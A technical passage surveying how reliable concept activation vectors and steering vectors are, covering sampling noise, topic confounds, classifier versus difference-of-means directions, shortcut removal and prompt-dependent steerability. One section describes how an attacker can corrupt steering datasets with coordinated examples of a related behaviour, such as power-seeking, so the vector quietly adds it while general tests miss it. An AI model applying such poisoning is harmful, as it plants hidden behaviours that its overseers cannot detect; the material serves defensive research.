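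The adversarial CAV method makes two changes. It first alters every concept and reference input slightly to raise the network's score for the class it already predicts for that input. This tends to push the two groups of activations apart, which leaves a wider gap for the boundary. It then trains ten classifiers on different random reference sets and averages their directions. The table gives the results for VGG16, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

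| Concept | Pictures to find | Recall with ordinary CAV | Recall with adversarial CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | Sharks | 18.4% (11.1) | 76.8% (3.4) |
| Tail | Cats | 51.9% (20.9) | 80.6% (6.4) |
| Fur | Cats | 42.9% (10.6) | 56.4% (4.0) |

Averaging may explain most of the gain in stability. Averaging ten independent results divides their standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2, and the standard deviations in the table fell by factors of 3.2, 3.3 and 2.7. This comparison is rough because recall isn't a simple average. Soni and colleagues report that averaging 100 classifiers instead of ten brought no further gain, whereas simple averaging would have reduced the standard deviation further. They did not test the altered inputs and the averaging separately.

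Sampling the reference activations only from directions perpendicular to the concept activations found slightly more sharks but did worse on both cat concepts. The standard deviation for "tail" was twice as high as with the simpler adversarial CAV.

### The noise from the concept examples

Both the 1/N law and the adversarial CAV address the randomness of the reference examples. But the concept examples are a sample too, and another researcher would have collected different pictures of stripes. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derive the covariance of the difference of means when both sets are random. Adding up the variances of the entries gives

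tr(Σc)/n + tr(Σr)/N

where Σc and Σr are the covariance matrices of the concept and reference activations. The 1/N law describes only the second term. The first stays the same however many reference examples a researcher adds.

An idealised calculation shows how much the direction can vary with the examples sampled. Suppose a researcher has 50 concept examples and 1,000 reference examples. Each activation has 4,096 entries, which vary independently with a variance of 1 within each group, and the squared distance between the two groups' true means is 100.

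The true difference δ has length 10, and the estimate is δ plus the error in the concept average minus the error in the reference average. The error in the concept average has a squared length of about 4,096/50 = 81.9, and the error in the reference average has one of about 4,096/1,000 = 4.1. In high dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and have predictable lengths, as *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) explains. The squared lengths therefore simply add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem:

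100 + 81.9 + 4.1 = 186.0

The estimate has length √186.0 = 13.6, but only its component along δ, which has length 10, is correct. The cosine between the estimate and the true direction is therefore 10/13.6 = 0.73.

Suppose the researcher repeats the estimate with 1,000 new reference examples and the same 50 concept examples. The two estimates share δ and the error in the concept average, which together have a squared length of 181.9. The cosine between them is 181.9/186.0 = 0.98, so they are only 12 degrees apart, but each is 43 degrees from the true direction. Even unlimited reference examples could not raise the cosine with the true direction above 10/√181.9 = 0.74.

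| Concept examples | Reference examples | Cosine between runs, same concept set | Cosine between runs, both sets new | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

A direction learned from 50 concept examples and 1,000 reference examples is much less accurate than one learned from 500 of each, although it uses slightly more examples in total. Removing it would leave 68% of the distance between the group means, compared with 38% for the direction from 500 of each. However, it looks more stable than the other direction if the researcher redraws only the reference examples.

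Testing the direction as a classifier would not reveal the problem, because classifying examples is much easier than finding the direction along which their means differ. The true means are ten standard deviations apart, so even a direction that is 43 degrees off can classify about 99.99% of new examples correctly.

Real activations are more complicated because their entries are correlated and some vary much more than others. Correlations make the lengths and angles less predictable, but the formula for the total variance still holds. The ratio of tr(Σ) to the squared distance between the means is therefore the main quantity to know. It is 41 in this example, and if it were smaller, the same 50 concept examples would give a more stable direction.

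The two terms also suggest how to split a budget between concept and reference examples. If both groups vary equally and a concept example costs 100 times as much as a reference example, the total variance for a given budget is lowest with ten reference examples for each concept example, because the best ratio is the square root of the cost ratio.

Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples in separate experiments, keeping the reference procedure fixed. More concept examples generally made the CAVs and sensitivities more stable for all four kinds of data, while TCAV scores were again less predictable. Wenkmann and Garreau don't prove a theorem for this case, and they warn that a larger concept set can still represent the concept badly.

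### Resampling both sets

A better test of sampling noise is to redraw both the concept and the reference examples. A researcher can do this without collecting anything new:

1. Split the concept examples at random into two halves, and do the same with the reference examples.
2. Compute one direction from the first half of each set and another from the second halves.
3. Take the cosine between the two directions, repeat with other random splits, and average the results. Call the average r.

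Each direction uses only half of the data, so r underestimates the stability of the full estimate. The Spearman–Brown correction, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) applies to brain recordings, adjusts for this by estimating the agreement between directions from two full-sized samples as 2r/(1 + r). The square root of that value estimates the cosine between the full estimate and the direction that unlimited examples of the same kind would give. The square root is needed because if two independent estimates each have a cosine of a with that direction, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is a².

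In the idealised case with 50 concept examples and 1,000 reference examples, each half has 25 concept examples and 500 reference examples. The directions from the two halves would have a cosine of 0.37, which the correction raises to 0.54. The square root of 0.54 is 0.73, which is the correct cosine between the full-sample direction and the true direction.

The halves must not overlap. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws samples with replacement from the original examples, so two samples share many examples. In the same idealised case, the cosine between two bootstrap estimates would be about 0.69, compared with 0.54 for two estimates from new data.

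Split halves also help when comparing the directions of two different concepts. Sampling noise lowers the cosine between their estimates even if the two concepts have the same true direction. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore split the patients in its training data into halves and measured how well the two halves' estimates of each direction agreed. It used that level of agreement, instead of 1, as the benchmark for the cosine between two directions, one for the cost of missed cases and one for the cost of false alarms.

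In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind on language models. Two models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty versus deception, and each contrast's direction was the difference between the means of its two sides. The stories cost about 48 cents per contrast, so concept examples are no longer scarce in this setting. The table gives the range of medians across three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

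| Stories per side | Cosine between independent estimates | AUROC on new stories |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |

Eight stories per side were enough to produce a direction that could be used to recognise its concept fairly well, but two directions from different samples of that size were typically more than 60 degrees apart. As in the idealised case, good classification was weak evidence that the direction was stable.

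The figures also fit the variance formula. If both sides vary equally, tr(Σ) is between five and six times the squared distance between the means, whether calculated from eight stories or from 128. The idealised case used a ratio of 41. These stories are much less noisy, possibly because each story's activation is already an average over many tokens. At a ratio of 5.5, a direction estimated from 50 concept examples and unlimited reference examples would have a cosine of about 0.95 with the true direction, instead of 0.74. Removing it would still leave about 31% of the group difference.

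Pairing the examples reduces the noise further, because whatever the two examples in a pair have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote their stories in pairs that share a premise, language and genre, but sampled the two sides separately for the figures in the table. When they kept the pairs together and split all the stories into halves of 500 per side, the directions from the two halves agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. The formula predicts about 0.98 for unpaired stories, so pairing reduced the noise roughly as much as using four times as much data would.

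Some concepts need many more examples than others. Directions stabilised more slowly when the stories on the two sides used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation were among the slowest 5% in every model. The ranking of concepts was nearly the same in all three models, and a pilot with eight stories per side predicted it fairly well. A developer could therefore run a small pilot to find out which concepts need the most data.

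Resampling measures only the variation within the collection the examples come from. Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions from one writing model's stories with directions from the other's, and the median cosine was about 0.87. Sampling noise alone would have left it near 0.99, so most of the difference came from the change of writer, and more stories from either writer alone would not have revealed it. Similarly, Schnoor and colleagues warn that a CAV can depend strongly on the choice of reference collection, which is often rather arbitrary.

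## Directions that point at something other than the concept

A larger sample makes an estimated direction more repeatable, but the direction may still represent something other than the concept. A linear classifier can find a direction that separates examples with the concept from those without it but differs from the direction along which the concept changes activations. If the examples of the concept also share a topic, the direction will also represent that topic. Mislabelled or deliberately planted examples can shorten or rotate the estimated direction.

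### Why a classifier's weights lean away from the concept

Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. A concept raises the first by 1 on average and doesn't affect the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). An unrelated signal, such as the length of the text, raises both numbers together. Within each group (texts with the concept and texts without it), each number has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

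If the two groups are equally large and normally distributed, a classifier that uses only the first number is right 69% of the time. A classifier that also uses the second number can do better by estimating the unrelated signal from it and subtracting that estimate from the first number. The best linear classifier does this with the direction (1, −0.8). Along this direction, the groups' average scores still differ by 1, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6, which raises the accuracy to 80%.

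The best separating direction, (1, −0.8), is 39 degrees away from the concept's direction. Training the classifier on a million examples would only make its estimate of (1, −0.8) more precise. Steering along this direction would raise the first number but also lower the second, and removing it would leave 62% of the distance between the group means.

The classifier's direction also depends on the unrelated signal. In a dataset where the correlation was −0.8, the best direction would be (1, 0.8), which is 77 degrees from (1, −0.8), even though the concept changes activations in the same way. The classifier's direction depends on scale too. If the first number were ten times as large, the difference of means would be (10, 0), which still points along the concept, but the classifier's direction would be (0.1, −0.8), 83 degrees away from it. *Navigating Neural Space* proves that logistic regression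 without regularisation has this problem.

Researchers who decode brain recordings met the same problem earlier. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) explains that a decoder can put weight on sources with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise those sources share with others. The usual remedy, from Haufe and colleagues (2014), is to multiply the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-number example, the variance of the first number across both groups is 1.25, because the gap between the groups adds 0.25. The product is (1.25 − 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.61, 0), which points along the concept again.

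*An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* (2026) calls the classifier a backward model because it infers the cause from the data. The corrected weights belong to a forward model, which estimates how the cause produces the data. Steering requires a forward model because it aims to change activations the way the concept would. This may help explain why, in AxBench, linear classifiers detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well.

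In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues apply the same correction to CAVs. They call a classifier's weights a filter and their alternative a pattern. They find the pattern by predicting each entry of the activation from the concept label, rather than the label from the activation. With two groups, the pattern equals the difference between their mean activations. Signals independent of the label average out, whatever their scale or correlations with other signals.

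### Tests with planted concepts

To measure how accurate estimated directions are, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images themselves, so that they could compute the real directions. They made two versions of each image, one with the concept and one without, and took the difference between the two activations as the real direction for that image. They then averaged the cosine similarity between this difference and the estimated direction over all images.

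They used three datasets:

- ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, and the planted concept was a timestamp printed on the image.
- The Pediatric Bone Age dataset contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, and the planted concept was extra brightness.
- FunnyBirds consists of computer-generated birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random.

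At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the real direction than the direction found by a support vector machine (the hinge-loss classifier). The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations first brought the classifiers' directions closer to the real one, but the difference of means was still closer. The difference of means was also less affected when Pahde and colleagues reduced the number of concept images or mislabelled some of them.

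This test somewhat favours the difference of means, because its yardstick is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. The yardstick shows how the concept changes the activations, which is what steering is meant to reproduce. It doesn't show which direction the network uses to make decisions, and that may matter more for removing the concept.

An inaccurate direction can also mislead a TCAV test, which measures whether a small step along the direction raises a class's score. Suppose a network's output in the two-number example depends only on the second number, which the concept doesn't affect. A step along the difference of means correctly leaves the output unchanged, but a step along the classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), lowers it for every image. The TCAV score would then be 0, which suggests that the concept strongly discourages the class.

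FunnyBirds can be used to check this on real networks. A network can only recognise a class by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the scores in VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0, another image-recognition network, were as far from 0.5 as possible. With the classifiers' directions they were closer to 0.5, which made the networks seem to rely on the parts less than they did. In ResNet-18, every method gave the maximum score, so an inaccurate direction does not always distort the result.

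### Removing planted shortcuts from image classifiers

A network that has learned to use a timestamp as a sign of cancer has a shortcut, and developers want to remove it. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a group of methods from Anders and colleagues (2022), represents the unwanted feature by a concept direction. In a later version called Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), Dreyer and colleagues (2024) retrain the network briefly with an extra penalty:

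λ(g·u)²

Here u is the direction of the unwanted feature, and g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the activation, so g·u is the rate at which the output changes along u. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method trains the network to stop responding to the part of the activation along u, rather than deleting that part as removal does.

The penalty works only if u is accurate. With u = (1, 0), the penalty is zero only when the network's output doesn't depend on the first number. With the classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), the penalty is zero when the gradient is (0.8, 1), because 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0, even though a network with that gradient still relies on the first number.

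Pahde and colleagues printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photographs in the training data, and on no photographs of other classes. They tested each network on a set of photographs that were all timestamped. VGG16's accuracy was 82% on clean photographs and 28% on timestamped ones. The table gives the accuracy on timestamped photographs before and after ten rounds of retraining with each kind of direction. They chose λ separately for each method, using validation images.

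| Network | Uncorrected | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The difference of means gave by far the best result in VGG16 and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only 2 points. Before the correction, an attribution method, which divides a prediction among the parts of the image, assigned 62% of the weight to the timestamp. This share fell to 55% with the support vector machine and 26% with the difference of means.

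The advantage was much smaller in the other networks. The difference of means beat logistic regression by only 1 point in the vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. The support vector machine, however, made that network worse than no correction. The vision transformer depended less on the timestamp to begin with, so there was less to gain from correcting it.

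Results for the brightness shortcut were also mixed. In VGG16, the difference of means raised accuracy on brightened X-rays from 0.50 to 0.75 without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. The support vector machine raised it to 0.70 but lowered accuracy on ordinary X-rays from 0.78 to 0.69. In EfficientNet-B0, the two methods tied at 0.75. In the vision transformer, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 0.62 against 0.61.

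An earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space* also includes results for ResNet-18 that are less favourable to the difference of means. On brightened X-rays it reached 0.67, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression. On timestamps it did best, with 0.73 against 0.60, but it lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 0.84 to 0.76. A more accurate direction therefore does not guarantee a better correction, because the network may need some of the information along that direction.

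Accuracy had less room to improve when the shortcuts were real. Some ISIC2019 photographs contain plasters, and VGG16's accuracy on photographs with a plaster pasted in was already 0.75. Using the difference of means raised it to 0.79, and using the support vector machine raised it to 0.78.

These results support using the difference of means to change a model. Pahde and colleagues point out that a classifier's weights are still better for detecting a concept, because detection benefits from cancelling unrelated signals.

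### When the concept examples share a topic

An unrelated signal cancels out of the difference of means only if it has the same average in both groups. If most of the concept examples happen to be about sport and the reference examples are not, the direction also includes the full difference between sport and other topics.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this error on purpose to measure its effect. They took ten concepts from AxBench, sorted the example instructions into five topic groups, and built two datasets of the same size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group.

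Each concept's vector was the average activation of its examples minus the average over all the classes, a difference of means whose reference includes the other concepts. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, the vectors' average steering score fell 46%, from 0.565 with the natural mix of topics to 0.306 with the skewed mix.

The loss occurred because the skewed vector pointed mostly in the direction of the overrepresented topic, with a cosine of 0.849. Pushing an activation by α along this vector moves it 0.85α along the topic direction and at most 0.53α along any direction perpendicular to it, including whatever distinguishes the concept from the topic. When Xenos and colleagues used their knowledge of the topics to delete the topic component, the score rose to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic caused the damage.

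A stability test would not have exposed the error, because any two random halves of the skewed dataset would share the same topic.

### Projecting out what other concepts share

A researcher usually doesn't know which confounds are present, so Xenos and colleagues look for variation that other concepts share. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), measures every activation from the average of the class means. For each class it then computes a matrix S, which gives the class's mean squared score along any direction, and combines the matrices:

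A = S(target) − r × average of S(other classes)

The method finds the k perpendicular directions along which A is largest and keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in their span. It selects a direction if the target's examples have large scores along it and the other classes' examples do not. The constant r sets how heavily the method penalises what the other classes share with the target.

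Suppose the target's examples have a mean squared score of 1.2 along the concept and 5 along the topic, while the other classes average 0.3 and 4. With r = 1, A is 0.9 for the concept and 1 for the topic, so the method would keep the topic first. With r = 2, A is 0.6 for the concept and −3 for the topic, so the concept would come first. The result can therefore depend heavily on r.

On the skewed dataset, CCS scored 0.543 without using topic labels, and its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic. Its score was 12% lower than with the natural mix of topics, compared with the 46% drop without the projection.

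The projection also helped on ordinary datasets. Adding it to a plain difference of means raised the AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the full method scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the difference of means and 1.03 for asking for the concept in the prompt. Over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, and from 36% to 10% with the difference of means.

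Part of this gain comes from tuning k and r separately for each concept. With the same k and r for every concept, the Gemma score was 0.70, still well above the difference of means. The best r ranged from 0 to 300. For some concepts it was 0, which means no penalty on the other classes, so the improvement for those concepts must have come from something other than removing shared variation.

CCS also depends on having other classes that vary along the confound. If every photograph of a chief executive shows a suit and no other class does, suits satisfy the method's criterion as well as chief executives do, so the projection would keep suits too. Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit in AxBench, but that number is enough only if the confound appears among them.

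A quicker check is to pass a direction through the model's last layer as if it were an activation and see which words it promotes. In an example from Xenos and colleagues, using Qwen3-8B and the concept of programming with dates, the difference-of-means vector promoted "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", which suggests a confound, while the CCS vector promoted terms from date-handling code. This check works best for concepts with a recognisable vocabulary.

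### Wrong examples in the dataset

Some of the examples may be wrong. Language models often generate the pairs that researchers use to compute steering vectors, and few people review them closely. An attacker who can edit the dataset could also add examples of a different behaviour.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested how much of this steering can tolerate. They used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, including power-seeking, survival instinct and resistance to correction. Each dataset had 800 training pairs, and the score was how much more strongly the model preferred the answer that showed the behaviour. They corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in one of three ways:

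- Random corruption replaced the pairs with strings of random characters.
- Mislabelling swapped the example that showed the behaviour with the one that didn't.
- Coordinated corruption replaced the pairs with examples of another behaviour.

Steering mostly kept working when 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that. Random corruption usually did little harm at any level. Mislabelling caused serious losses above about 20%, and coordinated corruption had the strongest effects.

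Part of this tolerance comes from the geometry of vector addition. In a separate experiment, Anderson and colleagues added artificial points directly to the activations, placed to turn the steering vector by a chosen angle. Steering weakened gradually as the angle grew, which suggests that a cone of directions around the original is effective. Results varied widely between trials at the same angle, and turning the vector sometimes improved steering, so the direction of the turn also matters.

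The cone is a finding about addition and offers no reassurance about removal, which is much more sensitive to errors of angle.

### Errors of length and errors of angle

The kinds of corruption affect the difference of means, δ, in different ways. Let p be the share of corrupted pairs, and suppose there are enough pairs that sampling noise is negligible.

With random corruption, both group averages move towards the same point, the average activation for random characters. The estimate becomes (1 − p)δ, which is shorter but points the same way. With mislabelling, each swapped pair contributes −δ instead of δ, so the estimate becomes (1 − 2p)δ. If half of the pairs are swapped, the estimate is zero.

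With coordinated corruption, the estimate is (1 − p)δ + pδ′, where δ′ is the difference of means for the other behaviour. This changes the angle as well as the length, unless the two behaviours have the same direction. The table shows the effect of corrupting 30% of the pairs, assuming δ and δ′ each have length one. The cosines of −0.67 and 0.80 come from pairs of behaviours that Anderson and colleagues tested.

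| Corruption | Push along the intended behaviour | Angular error | Push along the other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0° | |
| Random characters | 0.70 | 0° | |
| Swapped labels | 0.40 | 0° | |
| Opposed behaviour (cosine −0.67) | 0.50 | 24° | −0.17, up from −0.67 |
| Related behaviour (cosine 0.80) | 0.94 | 11° | 0.86, up from 0.80 |

In Anderson and colleagues' measurements, random corruption and mislabelling hardly changed the vector's angle but shortened it, and mislabelling shortened it more. They had fixed the steering strength in advance using clean data, so the shorter vectors steered more weakly. A developer who scales the vector to length one and then tunes the strength would avoid most of this loss. Removing a concept always uses a vector of length one, so errors in its original length don't affect removal.

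Errors in a direction's angle are harder to repair, because changing the steering strength cannot correct them. They can also introduce a second behaviour. Injecting examples of an opposed behaviour usually weakened steering towards the intended behaviour and made the model more favourable to the injected one, although in the two larger models the injected behaviour sometimes did not increase.

Injecting examples of a related behaviour is harder to notice because steering towards the intended behaviour barely weakens, and in several cases it improved. The corrupted vectors still add some of the injected behaviour. A developer would not find this with a general test either, since the vectors changed accuracy very little on a 100-question version of MMLU. They would have to test for the injected behaviour specifically.

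### Averages that resist outliers

Since the difference of means uses two averages, a natural defence is to replace each with a robust mean, an average designed so that a minority of bad examples can't move it far. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with a method by Lee and Valiant (2022). It uses the ordinary average to find a central region of the data, then gives points outside that region less weight the farther out they lie.

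On clean data, this method barely affected steering. With up to 30% random corruption, steering with the method worked as well as steering with only the good examples. With mislabelling, it nearly matched that result except at the highest levels of corruption. However, it improved the vectors from mislabelled data mainly by restoring their length, and barely changed their angle. Someone who already tunes the steering strength would therefore gain little from it against these two kinds of corruption.

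The robust mean is more valuable against coordinated corruption, which changes the vector's angle. If the injected behaviour was opposed to the intended one, the robust mean removed much of the damage to both. If the two behaviours were related, it could make the vector worse. When Anderson and colleagues injected power-seeking examples into a wealth-seeking dataset, the robust mean gave less weight to the genuine wealth-seeking examples. The resulting vector was closer to power-seeking than the one from the ordinary average.

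Most other robust means did not help, including the median of means, which splits the data into subsets, averages each one and takes a median of the averages. Quantum entropy scoring, which is meant to identify and discard outliers, often found none. Calculating a robust mean of the differences between paired examples also generally worked less well than calculating a separate one for each group.

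One likely reason is that these methods rely on assumptions that activations don't meet. Many of them assume that the good data are roughly normal, and they need on the order of d/p² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and p is the fraction of the data that is corrupted. With 4,096 dimensions and 20% corruption, that is about 100,000 examples, far more than the 800 pairs in the main experiments.

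Extra data did not solve the problem in practice, though. Anderson and colleagues repeated some tests with 8,068 training examples. The results varied less from run to run, but corruption did about as much damage as before, and the Lee–Valiant method still repaired only part of it.

A robust mean also favors whatever most of the examples have in common. In the topic-skew experiment, about 90% of the examples came from one topic group, so a robust mean would probably give less weight to the other 10%, the only examples that could have balanced the topic.

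### Denoising with sparse autoencoder features

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to strengthen the concept within each activation before computing a direction. They pass each example's activation through a sparse autoencoder and rank the autoencoder's features by how well they distinguish the two groups of examples. A feature ranks highly if its average strength differs greatly between the groups and its strength varies little within each group. They multiply the strengths of the top k features by a factor m, between 10 and 100, and leave the rest unchanged. Then they rebuild the activations, add back the part that the autoencoder did not capture, and compute a direction in the usual way.

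For the difference of means, this procedure has a simple result. Rebuilding changes each activation only by the extra amount of the chosen features, so the new direction is

δ + (m − 1)(Δ₁d₁ + … + Δₖdₖ)

where each d is the direction of a chosen feature and each Δ is the difference in its average strength between the groups. The noise in δ is still there, but it becomes a smaller share of the vector as m grows.

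Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 prompts per concept. The success rate is how much steering increases the share of responses that show the intended behaviour.

| Concept | Linear classifier | Linear classifier, denoised | Difference of means | Difference of means, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering the user) | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
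| Preference for immediate rewards | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

Denoising raised the success rate in every case, by an average of 9 points for the classifier and about 7 for the difference of means. The classifier may have gained more because its weights contained more unrelated signal to dilute.

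However, each of the 50 prompts counts for 2 points, so five of the six gains for the difference of means amount to one to three extra prompts. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values of k and five of m, which gave the denoised vectors up to 35 settings that the ordinary vectors didn't have. Some of the gain may come from this search.

A second experiment supports their explanation better. When they amplified features outside the top k, which should add noise, the success rate usually fell. Sometimes it stayed about the same, possibly because some of the concept was spread over those features too.

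The method can reduce noise that is unrelated to the labels, but it cannot separate a confound from the concept. It selects features by how well they distinguish the two groups. If a topic is much more common in one group than the other, features for that topic would distinguish the groups very well, and denoising would amplify them along with the concept.

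## When a concept has no single direction

Balanced topics and correct labels make the difference of means a better average, but even a precise average can describe hardly any of the cases it was computed from. Suppose a researcher computes a steering vector from pairs of activations, and the differences within the pairs fall into four equally common kinds.

| Difference within the pair | Length | Cosine with the average |
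|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 4.5 | 0.89 |
| (3, −3) | 4.2 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 3) | 3.2 | −0.32 |
| (−2, −2) | 2.8 | −0.71 |
| Average: (1, 0) | 1 | |

Steering vectors from two separate sets of 1,000 such pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. But every pair is at least 27 degrees from the average, and half of them point away from it. Collecting more pairs would not help, because the estimate of the average is already good.

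Suppose also that the model reads the behaviour in each input along that input's own difference vector. Adding the average vector then changes the four readings by 4, 3, −1 and −2, an average of 1. This mean effect equals the squared length of the average vector, so it can't be negative however much the difference vectors vary. A researcher who looked only at the mean would conclude that steering works, although it has the opposite effect on half of the inputs.

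### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies from input to input, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, most of them written by a language model to test the behaviour of other models. Each question has two possible answers, marked (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour being tested, such as a preference for immediate rewards. To compute a steering vector, they appended each answer's letter to the question, recorded the activation at that letter, and averaged the difference between the two activations over all the questions.

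Tan and colleagues measured the model's preference as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. Raising the difference by 1 multiplies the odds of the first answer by about 2.7. They measured the preference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. For example, if the preference rises steadily from −1 without steering to 1 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 2. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

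Steerability varied widely within every dataset, in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Datasets where steering worked well tended to have one broad cluster of slopes, while those where it worked poorly often had two clusters far apart, sometimes with one below zero.

Whether the intended answer was (A) or (B) explained part of this spread. Steering worked better with (B) for one dataset about accepting correction, and with (A) for one about self-awareness. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", it also mattered which one was intended. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the examples, so balancing alone evidently does not remove the effect.

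A preference for one answer letter could produce two clusters. For example, if a vector raises the preference for the behaviour by 1 and the preference for the letter A by 1.5, the slope is 2.5 when (A) is the intended answer and −0.5 when (B) is. Half of the inputs are then anti-steerable, although the average slope is 1. Balanced examples would cancel the letter's contribution to the vector only if that contribution were equally large in both orders, so some of it may remain.

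This differs from a model's ordinary habit of favouring one letter, which changes the preference before steering. A developer can correct for that habit by adjusting the scores, but the adjustment doesn't change the slope. In many datasets, most of the spread was unrelated to letters or to "Yes" and "No", and it remains unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model may represent some behaviours nonlinearly, or may represent several distinct behaviours where the researcher sees only one.

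The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. That suggests the difficulty depends mostly on the behaviour or its dataset, although two models are a small sample.

Tan and colleagues then added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts generally worked on the changed ones too (the rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), though less well on average. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for steering, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

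### Seven ways of writing the examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better prompts would produce more reliable vectors. They used 36 behaviours from the same collection, with 250 pairs to compute each vector and 500 questions to test it, all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They could bring out the behaviour, or its opposite, in three ways:

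- They filled in the answer.
- They added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour.
- They added five worked examples that showed or avoided it.

Prompts that use at least one of these fall into seven types. All seven produced vectors with a positive effect on average, and none was clearly better than the others. For every type, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on roughly a third of the test questions. The share of these anti-steerable inputs ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

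Vectors for the same behaviour often differed greatly between prompt types, with cosines ranging from 0.07 (86 degrees apart) to 0.86 (31 degrees). Braun explains in the later thesis that part of this difference comes from where the researchers record the activation. If the prompt includes a filled-in answer, they record it at the answer. If not, they record it just before the model answers, when the model is doing a different computation.

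The vectors pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. For many pairs of prompt types, the correlation across behaviours was above 0.8. The correlation across individual questions was much less consistent, and the vectors from prompts with only the five worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. Two vectors can therefore have similar average effects on a behaviour while helping with different questions.

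Braun notes that every test in the comparison used only the format with a filled-in answer, which may favour vectors computed from prompts of that type.

### Agreement between the pairs

Braun and colleagues looked for a property of the examples that would predict which behaviours respond to steering. They measured how well the examples agree by averaging the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the four-row example at the start of this section, agreement is only 0.14.

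The thesis also compares the length of a typical difference with that of the steering vector, which is the average of the differences. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel and the average is short. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones. If all the differences have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is one divided by this ratio. A ratio of 2 gives a cosine of 0.5, so even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference is about 60 degrees from the steering vector. At a ratio of 4, the angle is about 76 degrees.

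Such a vector can still be quite stable. At a ratio of 4, the variance formula predicts a cosine of about 0.94 between vectors from two separate sets of 250 pairs.

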